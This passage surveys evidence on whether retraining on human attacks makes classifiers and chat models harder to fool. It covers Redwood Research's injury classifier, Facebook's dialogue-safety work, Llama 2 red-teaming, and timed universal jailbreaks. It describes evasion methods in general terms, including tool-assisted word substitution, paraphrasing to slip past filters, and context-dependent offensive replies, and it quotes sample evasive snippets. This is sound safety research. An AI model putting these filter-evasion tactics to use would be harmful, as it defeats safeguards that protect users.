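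The validated rate dropped again in round 3, but by then the organisers had added film stills and images from social media. Li and colleagues suspect that the film stills were easier for the models because most of them show people, as do many of the photographs in the models' original training data. The drop is therefore weak evidence that retraining made the models harder to fool.

They offer two explanations for the rise in round 2. The first is that the crowdworkers may have learned the models' weaknesses faster than the models improved. In later rounds, people asked more questions that involved counting, reading text in the image or common sense. The second is that the models seem to have learned little from the examples. The table shows the smaller UNITER model's accuracy in percent on the saved test sets.

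| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 17.9 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| + round 1 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 18.7 |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 23.3 |

Each round's data raised accuracy on that round's test by only about 3 to 6 points, and the model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. In Adversarial NLI, by comparison, the first round's data raised BERT's accuracy on that round's test from zero to 44%. Scores on the next round's test didn't improve here, partly because those tests contain only questions that had fooled the retrained models. But the model was also unlikely to cope with new kinds of questions when it could barely answer the kind it had trained on.

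There was no fixed model for comparison, so the figures can't rule out that retraining made the models harder to fool. If the crowdworkers had improved a great deal by round 2, they might have fooled an unchanged model even more often than the retrained ones. The crowdworkers were also not necessarily the same people in each round.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* covers the same task on Dynabench, but it collected questions only once, so people never attacked a retrained model. The target model had won a 2020 visual question answering competition. Writers claimed to have fooled it on 43.71% of 75,669 questions, and validators confirmed 37.69%. That is close to the validated rates in rounds 1 and 3 of Li and colleagues' project, but each success took an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds, three to four times as long.

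The fooling rate and the number of tries in the Dynabench project are inconsistent. If the 75,669 questions include every attempt, writers needed about 2.7 attempts per confirmed success. But the total may leave out some failed questions, in which case the true fooling rate could have been nearer 19%.

The organisers of that project also tested a second version of the target model, trained with a different random seed and slightly different data. It answered 26.6% of the saved questions correctly, compared with 10.3% for the version that people had attacked. Training two other models on some of the adversarial questions raised their scores by about 4 to 5 points, not much more than the gains in Li and colleagues' rounds, but nobody tried to fool those models afterwards.

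## Redwood Research's injury classifier: time to find a failure

Redwood Research retrained a text classifier on three kinds of attack and then timed how long people took to fool it. Writers using an editing tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last retrained one. The comparison is unusually well controlled, so retraining very probably caused the slowdown. But the retrained classifier missed about as many injuries in ordinary stories as the original did, and Redwood's researchers still needed an hour or less to find obvious deaths that their classifier missed.

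### A filter for stories

The classifier filtered the output of a story-writing language model that the organisers had trained on fan fiction. The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, which the classifier scored from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. A failure is a sentence that introduces an injury but does not score above the threshold.

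Ziegler and colleagues defined injury broadly, as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it implied an injury or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. The choice of injuries was arbitrary. The researchers wanted a task that many non-experts could judge and a small model could do well, so that they could aim for far higher reliability than is usual in machine learning. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions by a future AI system, where even one failure might be too many.

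They therefore set the threshold very low, rejecting any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people who compared the filtered and unfiltered stories found little difference in quality.

### Three attacks

In the first attack, writers composed whole snippets (three sentences of story and a fourth containing the injury) with no help except the classifier's live score. This produced 1,492 training examples, but validators judged only 46% of them injurious, so the rest weren't real successes. Partway through, the organisers replaced the classifier with one trained on the examples so far, hoping to make writers find new ideas.

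In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the writers' snippets. The organisers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and validators then labelled them. This was much quicker than asking people to write new examples. It produced 12,514 examples, but only 21% were injurious.

For the third attack, the organisers gave writers an existing injurious snippet and a tool for disguising it. The tool highlighted the words that seemed to affect the classifier's score most. When a writer clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. Writers had to choose changes that kept the injury. This attack produced 4,904 training examples, 62% of them injurious.

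In one editing example from the paper, the original snippet has a character expecting to search over a hundred bodies in a building, and it scores 0.67. Substitutions and rewording bring the score down to 0.0059 after 19 minutes and 0.002 after 23 minutes, which is low enough to submit. By then the character is "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and it's debatable whether the text still describes an injury.

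Other successes required the reader to infer what had happened. In one, John promises to text about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and the last sentence is a text from him about snow. Surge AI, a data-labeling company that supplied some of the contractors, says they had to keep finding new strategies as the classifier learned to detect the old ones.

### Four classifiers for a fair comparison

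The organisers timed people against four newly trained classifiers, rather than the working models they had used during the project. They trained each successive classifier with the data from one more attack. The classifiers correspond to stages of the project but not strictly to four rounds, since each stage also introduced a new type of attack.

All four classifiers used the same pretrained network, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters. They also used the same amount of training data, because attack examples replaced some of the ordinary story snippets. For each one, the organisers trained 25 copies with different settings and random seeds, and chose the copy that missed the fewest injuries in validation data.

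The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Ziegler and colleagues report that the tool-assisted time rose at every step, but they show the times for the two intermediate classifiers only in a chart.

| Classifier | Attack data used in training | Minutes per success, with tool | Minutes per success, without tool | Injuries missed in ordinary text | Harmless sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
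| Baseline | None | 13 (12–14) | 20 (16–24) | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| + manual | Unaided writers | Between 13 and 26 | Not measured | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | Unaided writers, paraphrases | Between + manual and 26 | Not measured | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted | All three attacks | 26 (24–29) | 44 (31–67) | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The time to find a failure rose even at the first two steps, before the classifiers had trained on any tool-assisted rewrites. Training on examples from the simpler attacks therefore gave some protection against a stronger one.

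### Two weeks of timed attacks

The tool-assisted figures come from writers who worked over 14 days. The organisers put the four classifiers in a random order for each writer and assigned the next one each day, without saying which it was. Each writer spent at least three days on each classifier. The interface rescaled the scores so that the target always appeared to be 0.05, which kept writers from noticing differences between the thresholds.

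People clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two separate validators checked each rewrite, and a third person settled disagreements. The organisers divided the total working time on each classifier, including time spent on snippets that a writer gave up on, by the number of successful rewrites.

The writers produced 1,584 rewrites, and validators judged 84% of them injurious, which makes about 1,330 successes. If the writers spent equal time on each classifier, they must have worked between 330 and 460 hours in total.

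This is better evidence of causation than a comparison of successive rounds. In Adversarial NLI, several other things changed between rounds along with the training data. Here the same people attacked all four classifiers during the same two weeks, with the same tool and the same kind of starting snippet. Because the order was random, any fatigue or new tricks they learned affected every classifier about equally.

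The 20-round study left open whether extra data of any kind would have worked as well. Redwood's comparison helps answer this because its baseline was trained on the same amount of data, with ordinary snippets in place of the attack examples. The baseline was still easier to fool, so the attack examples helped more than ordinary snippets in resisting further attacks.

The last classifier also didn't gain by rejecting more of everything. It rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences, slightly fewer than the baseline's 25.5%.

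The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Combining the two published intervals puts the ratio between the tool-assisted times at about 1.8 to 2.3. If Ziegler and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling individual successes rather than whole people, the true range is wider, because one person's successes tend to resemble each other. Writers also attacked only one trained copy of each classifier, as in the question-answering trial.

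The result was similar in the smaller experiment without the tool. The time per success rose from 20 minutes to 44, a ratio of 2.2, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.5. In the abstract on the conference website, Ziegler and colleagues write that adversarial training tripled the time without the tool. Tripling is within the interval, but "doubled" better summarizes the paper's own figures.

### Half as many failures per hour

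With the tool, the time to find a failure doubled from 13 minutes to 26, so the rate fell from 4.6 failures per hour to 2.3. Without the tool, it fell from 3.0 per hour to 1.4.

That is a useful gain if each attack costs the attacker something, but it gives little protection against someone who needs only one success. Suppose failures turn up at random at a constant average rate. If a success takes T minutes on average, the chance of working for t minutes without finding one is

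e^(−t/T)

The chance that an hour's work with the tool finds no failure is 1% for the baseline and 10% for the last classifier. A classifier would need a T of 480/ln 2, or about 690 minutes, to have an even chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a failure being found. That is almost 27 times the 26 minutes Redwood reached, so T would have to double nearly five more times.

A reader made a similar point in the comments on Redwood Research's first results post, from May 2022. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was much easier to achieve than later ones would be. Ziegler replied that he too had hoped for more. He thought about 4,900 tool-assisted examples weren't many for a model of this size, and that larger models would learn more from each.

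By the post's calculation, finding a failure with the tool was also about 1,000 times cheaper than sampling ordinary stories at random. A random search for one failure of the baseline would cost about $10,000 in labeling, while the 13 minutes a contractor needed with the tool cost about $8. But another commenter objected that people looking for failures without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. The later experiment confirmed this. Writers without the tool took 20 minutes to find a failure of the baseline, so the tool made them only about 1.5 times as fast. Against the last classifier, it made them 1.7 times as fast.

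Ziegler and colleagues also mention an informal test in which the tool increased output tenfold. The timed experiment is better evidence of how much the tool helped with the kinds of examples contractors usually found. The tool may help more with blatant injuries, which take more work to disguise, but the researchers didn't time this.

### Old failures that nobody had found

Retraining can fix one weakness while creating another. To check for this, the organisers ran all four classifiers on the examples that writers had used to fool each one.

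Later classifiers caught most of the examples written against earlier ones, but examples that fooled the last classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the last classifier's failures mostly came from weaknesses that had been there from the start, not from side effects of retraining.

This comparison avoids much of the selection problem that affects the saved test sets in Adversarial NLI. The baseline and the last classifier are each tested on the other's failures, so selection affects both results in the same way. If the two differed only in random seed, each would catch about the same share of the other's failures. The large asymmetry must therefore come mainly from the training data.

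It also explains how the time could double without the classifier becoming safe. Suppose the baseline accepts injuries hidden in coded messages or behind cheerful language. Writers discover the coded messages first, and training on them removes most of that weakness. Writers then need longer to fool the classifier, but the cheerful sentences they eventually try would have worked on the baseline too.

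### Two or three misses in ordinary stories

The organisers also measured how often the classifiers miss injuries in text that wasn't written to fool them, since the language model in a story-writing system can produce injuries by chance. They collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones, and had at least two validators label each. They found 2,447 injuries. The second classifier missed three of these and the others missed two each.

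These counts are too small to show which classifier is best. If counts vary randomly, a count of two could easily come from a true average anywhere between 0.2 and 7. The last classifier could be several times more or less reliable than the baseline on ordinary text and still produce the same result.

All four classifiers were tested on the same snippets, so a significance test could compare two of them using only the snippets on which they disagreed. Even then, it would need far more data. If a retrained classifier fixed half of the baseline's misses and added no new ones, it would have to fix at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. That requires about 12 baseline misses, and so about 600,000 labeled snippets. Labeling them would cost about $200,000 at the rate implied by Redwood's first post.

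The number of misses depends on how ambiguous sentences are labeled. All four classifiers missed a sentence about a "past life", which technically implies that someone once died. The three earlier classifiers, including the baseline, also missed a sentence implying that a character named Alex had died, the only miss that the researchers considered clearly injurious. The last classifier caught that sentence but missed a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" last time, when he might only have been drunk.

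Ziegler and colleagues also estimated how often an injury would get through the whole system. This depends on both the share of injuries the classifier misses and how likely the story makes an injury. If the language model proposes 19 sentences with injuries before a harmless one, the classifier has to catch all 19. The researchers therefore gave more weight to stories for which the classifier rejected more proposals. They estimated a failure rate of 0.003% with the baseline and 0.002% with the last classifier, and both intervals reached down to zero.

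Without any filter, about 2.4% of sentences were injurious, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a classifier with a strict threshold, before any training on attacks. Looser thresholds gave more misses to compare, and the retrained classifiers still did about as well as the baseline. Retraining therefore probably didn't help or hurt much on ordinary text, which is plausible because the writers' examples looked so different from the language model's usual stories.

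### Milder successes, with severe ones still possible

Time to failure counts an ambiguous hint of injury and a graphic killing as one success each. To see whether the successes had become less serious, one researcher rated ten snippets written against each classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (an explicit, maximally severe injury), without knowing which classifier the writer had attacked. Successes against the more heavily retrained classifiers received somewhat lower ratings on average.

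In the worst example from the baseline's sample, one character tells another to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" The worst example for the last classifier begins with a woman jumping to her death and meeting her mother in the afterlife. Her death doesn't count because it is in the opening sentences. The injury that counts is her father's death, which is implied in the last sentence when he is in the afterlife too.

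If this difference is real, the doubling understates the improvement, because an equally severe success would have taken more than twice as long to find. But ten snippets per classifier is a small sample. If the ratings in each sample had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gap of 2 points could be due to chance. The ratings also reflect one person's judgment.

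A labeling mistake made mild successes more common in the timed results. Because of a misunderstanding with the labeling company, validators of the ordinary test set could answer only "yes" or "no", not "unsure". The organisers kept this restriction for the attack test set, so some borderline snippets were counted as successes. Validators disagreed about 10.2% of the attack examples, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. If writers submitted more borderline examples against the last classifier, stricter validation would have widened the gap in time to find a failure.

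The contractors' instructions also encouraged mild examples. Contractors were told to get the lowest score they could while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely noticeable. Researchers at Redwood took a different approach, and after about an hour with the tool, one of them found a sentence that the classifier accepted even though it begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". The rest of the sentence is a list of military suggestions involving camouflaged ships and spies, and the story before it is a gentle conversation about a garden.

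A team member later took about 40 minutes to find a similar example, in which the man's eyes explode. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. These cases show that the classifier would accept more severe injuries than the mild ones in the contractors' successful examples. The researchers didn't time themselves against the baseline, so the cases don't show whether retraining had made severe failures harder to find.

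### Redwood's later assessment

The first post said that retraining had made the classifier significantly harder to break and described the work as progress towards making advanced AI systems safer. Redwood later added a note at the top calling the post's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". In an August 2022 interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". In September, he published a fuller account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his LessWrong username, dmz (2022).

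Redwood didn't withdraw the measured doubling, but it changed its interpretation of the result. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. The September post says the project fell well short of this aim because injuries still got through in random samples, retraining didn't reduce how often this happened, and severe failures remained.

It also reports that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it labeled more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation data harmless, although most of them were injurious. It could still reject many of them because the threshold actually used was about 0.002. Raising a rewrite's score from 0.001 to 0.01 is therefore enough to block it, even though a score of 0.01 is still an estimated 99% chance that the text is harmless.

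According to dmz, much of the apparent gain may have come from recognising the style of the attack examples. The tool tended to leave odd phrases in the text, such as "perchance encounter". About 10% of snippets in the main set of ordinary training stories were injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. A classifier that learned only to spot edited text would therefore tend to give such text a higher score, and because the threshold was so low, a small increase could be enough to cross it.

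The time per success also doubled in the experiment without the word-substitution tool, which is some evidence that the classifier wasn't relying only on traces of the tool. But it had also trained on unaided writers' examples and could have learned their habits. Some of the people in the timed trials may have written training examples themselves. A better test would be to give the classifiers harmless snippets edited with the same tool. If the last classifier rejected many more of these than the baseline did, much of its gain would come from recognising the style.

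A reader commented on the September post that GPT-3 missed the injury in the exploding-eyes example when asked directly, but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because the team had searched for an example that fooled its own classifier. He said the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools.

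dmz suggests several changes that might have produced a larger gain:

- Reward writers for finding the most severe failures, and train on those.
- Retrain much more often. The organisers updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted examples, so writers could keep repeating simple tricks. With many small rounds, the classifier might have learned to block each trick and forced writers to look elsewhere.
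- Count only vividly described injuries, and train the language model itself to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A model would then have to know how to describe an injury in order to fail, which is closer to the deliberate misbehaviour that concerns Redwood.

In the interview with Filan, Ziegler proposes using two definitions of injury. The organisers would train the classifier to reject anything that might be an injury, but count a failure only when the injury was clear. The actual project used the broad definition both for training and for counting failures, which left no safety margin and meant that borderline sentences counted as failures.

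Because the team made choices it now considers mistakes, dmz doesn't present the project as proof that adversarial training can't achieve high reliability. Making the proposed changes would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team instead moved to simpler tasks in which software could check the answers. This let the team try new attacks and retrain faster than it could with human contractors.

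## Dialogue and chat models under repeated attack

People have also attacked successive versions of conversational systems. The clearest result comes from an offensive-language classifier that Facebook researchers retrained in 2019. The share of attackers' messages that got past it fell from 74% to 18% over three rounds, then rose again when writers could draw on an ongoing conversation. Later figures for chat models suggest that finding a failure came to take four times as much work in one case and about forty times as much in another, but the versions differed in much more than their training data.

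### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to detect offensive messages, starting with about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. They could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point.

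The organisers collected 1,000 successful messages per round and used 800 of them for training, along with nine times as many safe messages from ordinary conversations. From round 2, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one to count as successful. The software recorded both classifiers' verdicts on every message, including failed attempts, so the original classifier serves as a fixed model. The figures in the table are sums of the published categories.

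| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that fooled the original | Messages that fooled the newest | Messages that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | (same classifier) | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 75.8% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| 4, within a conversation | 2.89 | 94.5% | 78.2% | 76.8% |

The original classifier became no harder to fool, so the writers weren't getting worse. In round 3 it missed 83% of the messages, while the retrained classifier missed 19% of the same messages, so differences between groups of writers can't explain the gap. The comparison may understate the benefit of retraining, because in practice the writers were working against the newest classifier. The original caught only about 4% of the round 3 messages that the newest one missed.

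Part of the improvement came from labeling more text offensive. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained on all three rounds caught 86% of the offensive ones, compared with 82% for the original, but it also wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones, roughly two and a half times as many as the original. The same shift could have blocked a larger share of attackers' messages, which are probably closer to the borderline. The fooling rates are also unvalidated, because two crowdworkers reviewed each safe message but Dinan and colleagues describe no such check on the offensive ones.

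The project also provides some evidence on whether training examples have to come from attackers, which the 20-round study left open. The organisers collected 3,000 more offensive messages from people who were not trying to fool a classifier. They compared classifiers by their F1 for offensive messages, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flags that were correct. On the round 3 test set, a classifier trained on all 3,000 ordinary messages scored 13.7, while one trained on only the first round of attacks scored 32.1.

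The round 3 messages had all fooled a model trained partly on the same attacks as the second classifier, so this test should have been harder for that classifier than for the one trained on ordinary messages. The second classifier still scored higher, which is good evidence that attack examples were more useful. But the test set contained only 100 offensive messages, and nobody attacked the other classifier live.

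### Adding a conversation

In round 4, the organisers showed writers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. This made the task easier because the target model had been trained only on isolated messages, and a message can be harmless alone but cruel in context. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as a reply to someone asking whether to hurt themselves.

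The size of the setback is unclear because two of the published figures conflict. If each message has a chance p of success, the chance of earning a point in two tries is

1 − (1 − p)²

For round 2, a fooling rate of 31.1% gives an expected score of 2.6 out of 5, and for round 3, a rate of 18.3% gives 1.7. Both are close to the reported scores. For round 4, the reported rate of 76.8% would give 4.7, but the reported score is 2.89, which corresponds to a rate of about 35%. From round 3 to round 4, the fooling rate therefore roughly doubled if the reported score is right, or quadrupled if the reported rate is right.

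Three rounds of retraining gave limited protection once writers could use a kind of input the model hadn't trained on, as with emoji in the hate speech project. The organisers trained new classifiers on the round 4 messages, and those that could read the preceding conversation did better on saved tests. The organisers didn't ask people to attack the new classifiers.

### Chatbots with a safety filter

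Facebook researchers next had people attack chatbots directly. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers held 14-message conversations with a bot and tried to provoke it into saying something offensive. Three other people checked the labels. The table covers four of the ten bots, all based on BlenderBot.

| Bot | Replies collected | Offensive replies |
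|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,841 | 29.4% |
| With the classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 881 | 22.4% |
| With a newer classifier | 5,268 | 9.9% |
| No filter, but trained to change the subject | 7,182 | 19.3% |

These bots are alternative designs, not versions retrained in successive rounds. The two classifiers had the same sources of labeled training data, and Xu and colleagues attribute the newer one's better test scores mainly to improved pretraining. The difference between 22.4% and 9.9% is therefore another sign that the base model can matter a lot.

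Xu and colleagues caution against using these rates to evaluate the bots because the crowdworkers' skill and experience varied during collection, and their analysis supports this warning. The odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation and by about 4% with each further task a person completed. People who went on to do many tasks had also been more successful in their first one. This last finding makes it more plausible that skilled writers left the 20-round study as the updated model became harder to fool.

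The organisers then trained a classifier on the attack conversations, but tested it on 180 saved conversations instead of running another attack. In a later version of the work, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) explain that a fixed set removes variation in crowdworkers' skill. But it also prevents anyone from looking for the new classifier's weaknesses.

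On the saved conversations, people judged 55.0% of replies acceptable with no filter, 87.2% with the newer classifier from the table and 94.4% with the one trained on attacks. Switching from the newer classifier to the attack-trained one cut unacceptable replies from about 23 to 10. The attack-trained filter also changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in ordinary chat, compared with 2.6% for the classifier it replaced, so the improvement didn't come simply from flagging more. The improvement looks real, but there is no failure rate for the retrained system in live conversations.

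### Llama 2 and violations per hour

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of openly released language models, reports the average number of prompts per person per hour that led the model to break the safety rules. For the smallest chat model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several cycles of attack and refinement. The average time to find a violating prompt therefore rose from about 33 minutes to 133.

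That is a larger relative gain than Redwood's doubling of the time to fool its injury classifier, but the evidence is much weaker. More than 350 people, including specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, law and election fraud, took part in Meta's red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). The paper doesn't report how many people attacked each version or for how long. If ten people spent four hours each on the last version, they would have found about 18 violating prompts, and chance alone could easily have made that 14 or 22.

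A failure was a single response that broke the rules, and the hourly count weights all failures equally. But participants rated the risk of each conversation on a five-point scale, so one failure could be much more serious than another.

The count also cannot isolate the effect of retraining on attacks. Meta's safety training included examples of good answers, human comparisons between answers, and a method that trained the model to respond as if it had received a safety instruction. The organisers report no parallel attack on an unchanged version of the model, so changes in the participants or their methods could also have affected the count.

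The paper also reports that, on average, 90% of the prompts that had produced violations in one exercise no longer did so with the next version. But these were old attacks, and the organisers had used data from the exercises to train the model. Some prompts might also have failed on a second try against the same version, since a chat model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Only the hourly count includes new attacks, which people could adapt to the changes in the model.

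Together, the two figures suggest that attackers found new prompts to replace many of those that had stopped working. If they could only reuse old prompts, and each update blocked 90% of them, the hourly count would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.18 after one update and to 0.018 after two. It fell by only 75% over the whole series, an average reduction of 37% per update if there were three updates.

Excessive refusal is probably not the main reason for the improvement. In a separate experiment, wrongful refusals rose with the amount of safety data but still affected only about 0.05% of prompts in Meta's ordinary helpfulness tests. They were much more common for harmless prompts containing words such as "bomb".

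### Hours to a universal jailbreak

More recent tests often use a much stricter definition of failure, in which the attacker must find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past a system's safeguards that works across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to break one and more than 7 hours to break the other. Both tests used requests related to biological misuse, and both successful jailbreaks produced a high rate of compliance.

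The later system may not have been a new version of the earlier one. The institute doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same company. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as happening "between model generations", but the report itself doesn't make that claim. The report also doesn't give the number of attackers.

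The two times also measure different kinds of work. For the earlier system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The later system required a new method, but it might also have taken only minutes to break if someone else had already published one.

Even without this difference, two successes would be very little data. Suppose each time comes from one success and successes occur at random at a constant average rate, as assumed earlier for Redwood's classifier. A 95% interval for the true ratio would then run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The later system was probably harder to break, but "40 times" is not a precise estimate.

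Retraining was only one possible cause of the progress. The UK AI Security Institute links it to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. General capability seems a less likely explanation here than when Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

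The gain was also uneven across subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) contrasted 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. An attacker interested in a less protected subject might therefore notice little improvement.

Anthropic has collected far more hours of human attack, but the available figures don't show whether retraining helped. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme that rewarded universal jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the classifiers guarding it. Participants had to obtain detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers estimate that people spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated the estimate using participants' own reports, which may have made it too high. The total combines everyone's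 work against one defence, so it doesn't measure time to failure or allow a comparison between versions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) largely follows the same procedure with a newer defence, but uses eight questions instead of ten. An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. To exclude people who weren't really attacking the system, the organisers count queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That rule could complicate comparisons between versions, because a stricter classifier would push more users over 5%. The recorded amount of attack work could then rise even if people behaved as before.

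### One bad reply or a method that works repeatedly

The number of requests a jailbreak must work on can greatly change how large an improvement appears. Suppose a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working on each of ten requests, independently. The chance that it works on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If a new safeguard lowers the chance for each request to 70%, the chance for all ten falls to 2.8%. Success on individual requests has fallen by less than a quarter, while success on all ten has become 12 times rarer. If the jailbreak had to work on eight requests instead, its chance of success against the new safeguard would be 5.8%, about twice as high as for ten.

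A method that gets past a filter once will often do so again, so real requests aren't independent and the actual difference would be smaller. Still, a fortyfold rise in the time needed for a universal jailbreak is compatible with a much smaller fall in the success of individual attacks. That rise and the fall from 74% to 18% in the 2019 classifier's fooling rate measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

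Counting offensive conversations instead of offensive replies can make an improvement look smaller. In the chatbot study, the newer filter reduced the share of offensive replies from 29.4% to 9.9%, a fall of two-thirds. Each conversation contained about seven replies. If replies were offensive independently of one another, the share of conversations with at least one offensive reply would fall only from 91% to 52%.

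A developer could separate the effect of retraining a chat model from the effect of updating its filter by keeping the old versions of both and having people attack all four combinations, with controls like Redwood's. If people took longer to fool the new model than the old one when both used the old filter, the change to the model would have helped, though not necessarily because of the attackers' examples.

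## Why fooling rates level off

Retraining often lowered the fooling rate once or twice and then had little further effect. The rate barely changed between rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, between rounds 3 and 4 of the hate speech project, and between the last two emoji rounds. There are at least four possible reasons. Repeated retraining may inherently stall, writers may switch to exploiting other weaknesses, people may disagree about the labels of the remaining examples, or the base model may be unable to learn from the examples.

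The hate speech data give some support to switching, and a weak base model clearly held back one question-answering system. Disputed labels probably account for a minority of the remaining failures, and no project shows clear signs of the stall that is possible in theory. The last step in the hate speech data may need no special explanation, because the last two models were trained on almost the same data.

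### How retraining improves a model at first

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, treat repeated data collection as a mathematical procedure. They start with a population of texts that matter, an ordinary training set, and a family of classifiers that includes a perfect one. Each cycle then has three steps:

1. Model builders train a classifier on the current data. It gets at most a share ε of that data wrong.
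2. Writers attack the classifier and return everything in the population that it gets wrong, in proportion to how common each text is.
3. The organisers mix the original data with every batch of failures so far, giving each equal weight, and the model builders train the next classifier on the mix.

The second step is idealized, since real writers find only some of a model's failures. The measure of success is also unusual, because it is the error rate of a majority vote among all the classifiers trained so far rather than the error rate of the newest one.

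If ε were zero, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, because it would have been trained on that mistake. No two classifiers would then be wrong about the same text, so a majority vote of three would always be right.

Suppose ε is 5% and the original data match the population. The first classifier gets at most 5% of texts wrong. Those failures make up half of the second classifier's training data, so the second classifier can get at most 10% of them wrong without exceeding its 5% limit. The two are therefore wrong together on at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of texts.

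For the third classifier, each earlier batch of failures is a third of the data, so it can get up to 15% of each wrong. It shares at most 0.75% of texts with the first classifier's errors and 1.5% with the second's, since the second may be wrong on up to 10% of the population. A vote of three fails only when at least two members fail, so its error rate is at most

0.5% + 0.75% + 1.5% = 2.75%

The general bound is 11ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the original data differ from the population, the bound grows by 8εd, where d measures how much the distribution of the classifiers' disagreements differs between the two.

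### How it can stall

Shirali and colleagues also prove that this progress can stop after only two rounds of attack, which produce two retrained classifiers in addition to the original.

Their theorem requires 1/ε to be a whole number and the family of classifiers to be able to label some set of 8/ε² texts in every possible way. (The size of the largest such set is called the VC dimension.) For any mixing weights and any number of classifiers from three up, there is a population and a sequence of classifiers that follows all the rules, yet whose majority vote is wrong on at least ε²/8 of the population, even if some classifiers get more votes than others.

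The proof yields a small example. Let ε be 10%, and let the population be 800 equally common texts.

| Classifier | Texts it gets wrong | Error on its training data | Error on all 800 texts | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2nd | 1, and 21 to 39 | 3.75% | 2.5% | (votes can tie) |
| 3rd | 1, and 40 to 58 | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.125% |
| 20th | 1, and 363 to 381 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.125% |
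| 21st | 1 to 20 again | 9.4% | 2.5% | 0.125% |

Every classifier gets text 1 wrong, so every vote does too. The rules permit this because text 1 is one of the 20 failures in each batch, so getting it wrong means getting 5% of that batch wrong. By the 21st classifier, each batch makes up less than 5% of the training data, so the classifier can get a whole old batch wrong again and stay under the 10% limit.

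In this example, the newest classifier's own error rate never falls, and all the gain comes from voting. But in the projects described so far, writers attacked one model at a time. Even when Adversarial NLI used several copies, the software picked one at random instead of taking a vote. So the theorem doesn't predict when a fooling rate will level off. The hate speech rate did stop falling after its third target model, but that match with the theorem is probably a coincidence.

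The theorem also shows only that the procedure can stall. By the 20th classifier, text 1 makes up nearly 5% of the training data, about 38 times its share of the population. For the procedure to stall, the learner would have to keep getting text 1 wrong despite this, and most training methods would probably learn it. In the 20-round study, the fooling rate kept falling well past the third model, although the study used only ten passages.

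### Simulated rounds and a design with nine classifiers

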